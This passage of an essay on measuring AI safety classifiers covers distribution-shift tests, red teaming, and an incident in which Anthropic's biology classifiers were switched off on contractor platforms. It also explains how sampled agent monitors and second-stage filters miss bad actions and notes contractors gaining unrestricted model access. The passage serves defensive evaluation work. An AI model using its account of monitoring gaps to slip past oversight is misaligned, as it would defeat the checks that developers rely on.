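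In a two-sample test, the developer trains a second classifier to tell the training prompts from new ones. If it can't do better than chance, the two sets are probably similar. Kumar and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding and trained a linear classifier on equal numbers of training and test prompts. Its AUC was 0.503, about chance, when both halves came from the training data. When the test prompts came from public sets of harmful requests, the AUC was 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.998 for AdvBench.

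The result also gives a rough estimate of the divergence term in the Ben-David bound:

½ × divergence ≈ 1 − 2 × error

Here the error is the share of prompts that the second classifier assigns to the wrong set. Half the divergence is 0 when the error is 50% and 1 when the error is 0%. Kumar and colleagues report only the AUC, which is 0.964 for HEx-PHI and 0.998 for AdvBench. If the scores in each set follow bell curves of equal width, those AUCs correspond to errors of about 10% and 2%, which make half the divergence about 0.80 and 0.96. With values that high, the bound allows a classifier to be wrong about nearly every prompt.

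Their models did much better than that, and the most unfamiliar test set wasn't consistently the hardest. These are the shares of prompts that got a harmful answer after standard training:

| Test set | AUC against training prompts | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 22.1% | 33.3% | 10.9% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 28.9% | 35.2% | 17.8% |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 15.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% |

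AdvBench was the easiest dataset to distinguish from the training data, yet two of the three models failed on it least often. Its prompts have a distinctive style, and a classifier can detect differences in style that have no bearing on danger. A two-sample test is more useful for choosing what to label than for predicting failures. The developer can rank new prompts by how different they look from the training data and have people read the most different ones.

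The divergence test compares only the texts, so it can entirely miss concept shift, where the correct labels change but the texts don't. If a company decides to block ransomware requests that were labeled harmless in its training data, the estimated divergence can be 0 even though the classifier misses every one of them.

A two-sample test compares whole sets of prompts, but a system can also check whether each prompt is unfamiliar as it arrives. One common method measures how far the prompt's activations are from the training average, relative to how much the training prompts vary. If a feature averages 0.20 in training with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.40 is four standard deviations away. The system can send prompts that are far from the average to a person or a larger model instead of trusting the classifier's score.

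Most unfamiliar prompts are harmless, because people are always asking about new films and new software. If a detector for unfamiliar prompts flags 1% of ordinary traffic, reviewers get 10,000 cases per million conversations. The detector also misses hazards that the developer has labelled harmless. If a chemical-weapons classifier was trained on many ransomware requests labelled harmless, the detector won't flag another one as unfamiliar.

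*Estimates from confidence.* If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, you can estimate its recall by adding them up. Suppose it scores 900 new prompts at 0.02 and 100 at 0.90, with a threshold of 0.5. The expected number of dangerous prompts is 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.90 = 108, of which it catches 90, so the estimated recall is 83%. But if 200 of the low-scoring prompts are about stealing orchids, which the classifier never learned to treat as dangerous, its recall is 90 out of 290, or 31%.

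A variant uses labelled validation prompts to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier gets 5% of these prompts wrong, the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it. The share of new prompts that fall below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. This corrects for general overconfidence, but not for confident errors on a new hazard. Neither estimate changes when the policy changes but the texts stay the same.

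A developer can train two classifiers on different samples of the data and count how often they disagree on new prompts. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so if they disagree on 8% of prompts, their error rates add up to at least 8%, and at least one has an error rate of 4% or more. This minimum holds however the new prompts differ from the training data, and calculating it doesn't require labels for the new prompts.

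Agreement between two classifiers doesn't put an upper limit on their errors, because both can make the same mistake. If both learned to treat ransomware requests as harmless, they could agree on every prompt and miss every ransomware request. Agreement on ordinary traffic is also weak evidence of recall, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless and two classifiers that never flag anything agree perfectly.

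These methods are good for finding prompts that a person should review, but they can't prove that a classifier covers a hazard. The developer also has to relabel some examples by hand after a policy change.

### Expert red teaming

Experts can find gaps that no list of categories would suggest, because they know which questions matter in their field and try another approach when one fails. They can also tell when an answer that looks dangerous is useless.

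Test results depend heavily on who does the testing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz on Anthropic's August report, notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied on those other sources would have judged the same classifiers to be more robust.

Two teams searching separately can roughly estimate how many gaps both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 5 of these are the same. The second team found a quarter of the first team's gaps, so its 15 may be about a quarter of all the gaps, which would make 60 in total. The teams have found 30 between them, so roughly 30 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy gaps and miss the difficult ones.

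Red teaming doesn't produce a miss rate, because experts search for failures instead of sampling requests. It also tends to follow the developer's list of hazards. For example, teams that Anthropic asks to find chemical-weapons jailbreaks will not report that the classifier ignores fraud. A developer could have the experts spend some of their time proposing hazards that aren't on the list, then test the unchanged classifier on those hazards.

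### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

Even a classifier with perfect recall can't detect hazards in traffic it doesn't screen. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and April 2026.

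The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and turned off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

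Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other sources. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5's recall for harmful biology. If Anthropic has records of which contractors were attacking the models on purpose, it could estimate that recall by checking what share of their harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 marked.

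Testing the classifier's accuracy could not have found this gap, so a developer has to test every route by which a request can reach the model, including internal tools and contractors' platforms. Antivirus companies do this kind of test with a harmless standard file that every scanner treats as a virus. A developer could likewise train its classifiers to flag a harmless code phrase, send the phrase through every route each day, and check that the system both blocks and records it. This test would have exposed the contractor gap on the first day.

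Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's main worry about the incident is that it makes similar mistakes more likely to exist elsewhere. He adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them. He also mentions a few contractors who obtained an access key that let them talk to Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions.

Screening only a sample of actions also lowers recall. One of Anthropic's monitors for misbehaviour by its own AI agents reads 25% of certain actions. If such a monitor caught 95% of the bad actions it read, it would catch about 24% of all the bad actions in that group. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. These monitors look for a different problem from a biology classifier, but developers of either should measure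 recall for the whole system, after any sampling and second-stage review.

Anthropic has since started to close some of these gaps. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### What laws and company policies require

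The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to document the results. The accompanying voluntary code of practice names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review whether their safeguards are adequate, and how they use outside assessors.

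Neither law sets a minimum recall for a safety classifier or requires developers to test it on a hazard left out of training. A company could comply with both by testing its biology classifier thoroughly on biology. The code's list of four risks doesn't include ordinary fraud, so a developer that follows the list closely has little reason to check whether its classifiers catch fraud.

Companies' own policies focus on jailbreaks. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes tests for jailbreaks and misuse, as well as evaluations by outside organisations, and says that voluntary frameworks overlap considerably in their core requirements. Its scaling policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. By the time its models can automate a given amount of AI research, Anthropic plans for its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme,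 which pays outsiders to report them. The UK institute's results suggest that this target may be too low.

The choice of hazards in these policies also limits what gets tested. Anthropic's August risk report has separate threat models for misaligned AI, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not for cyberattacks, an omission Mowshowitz calls odd.
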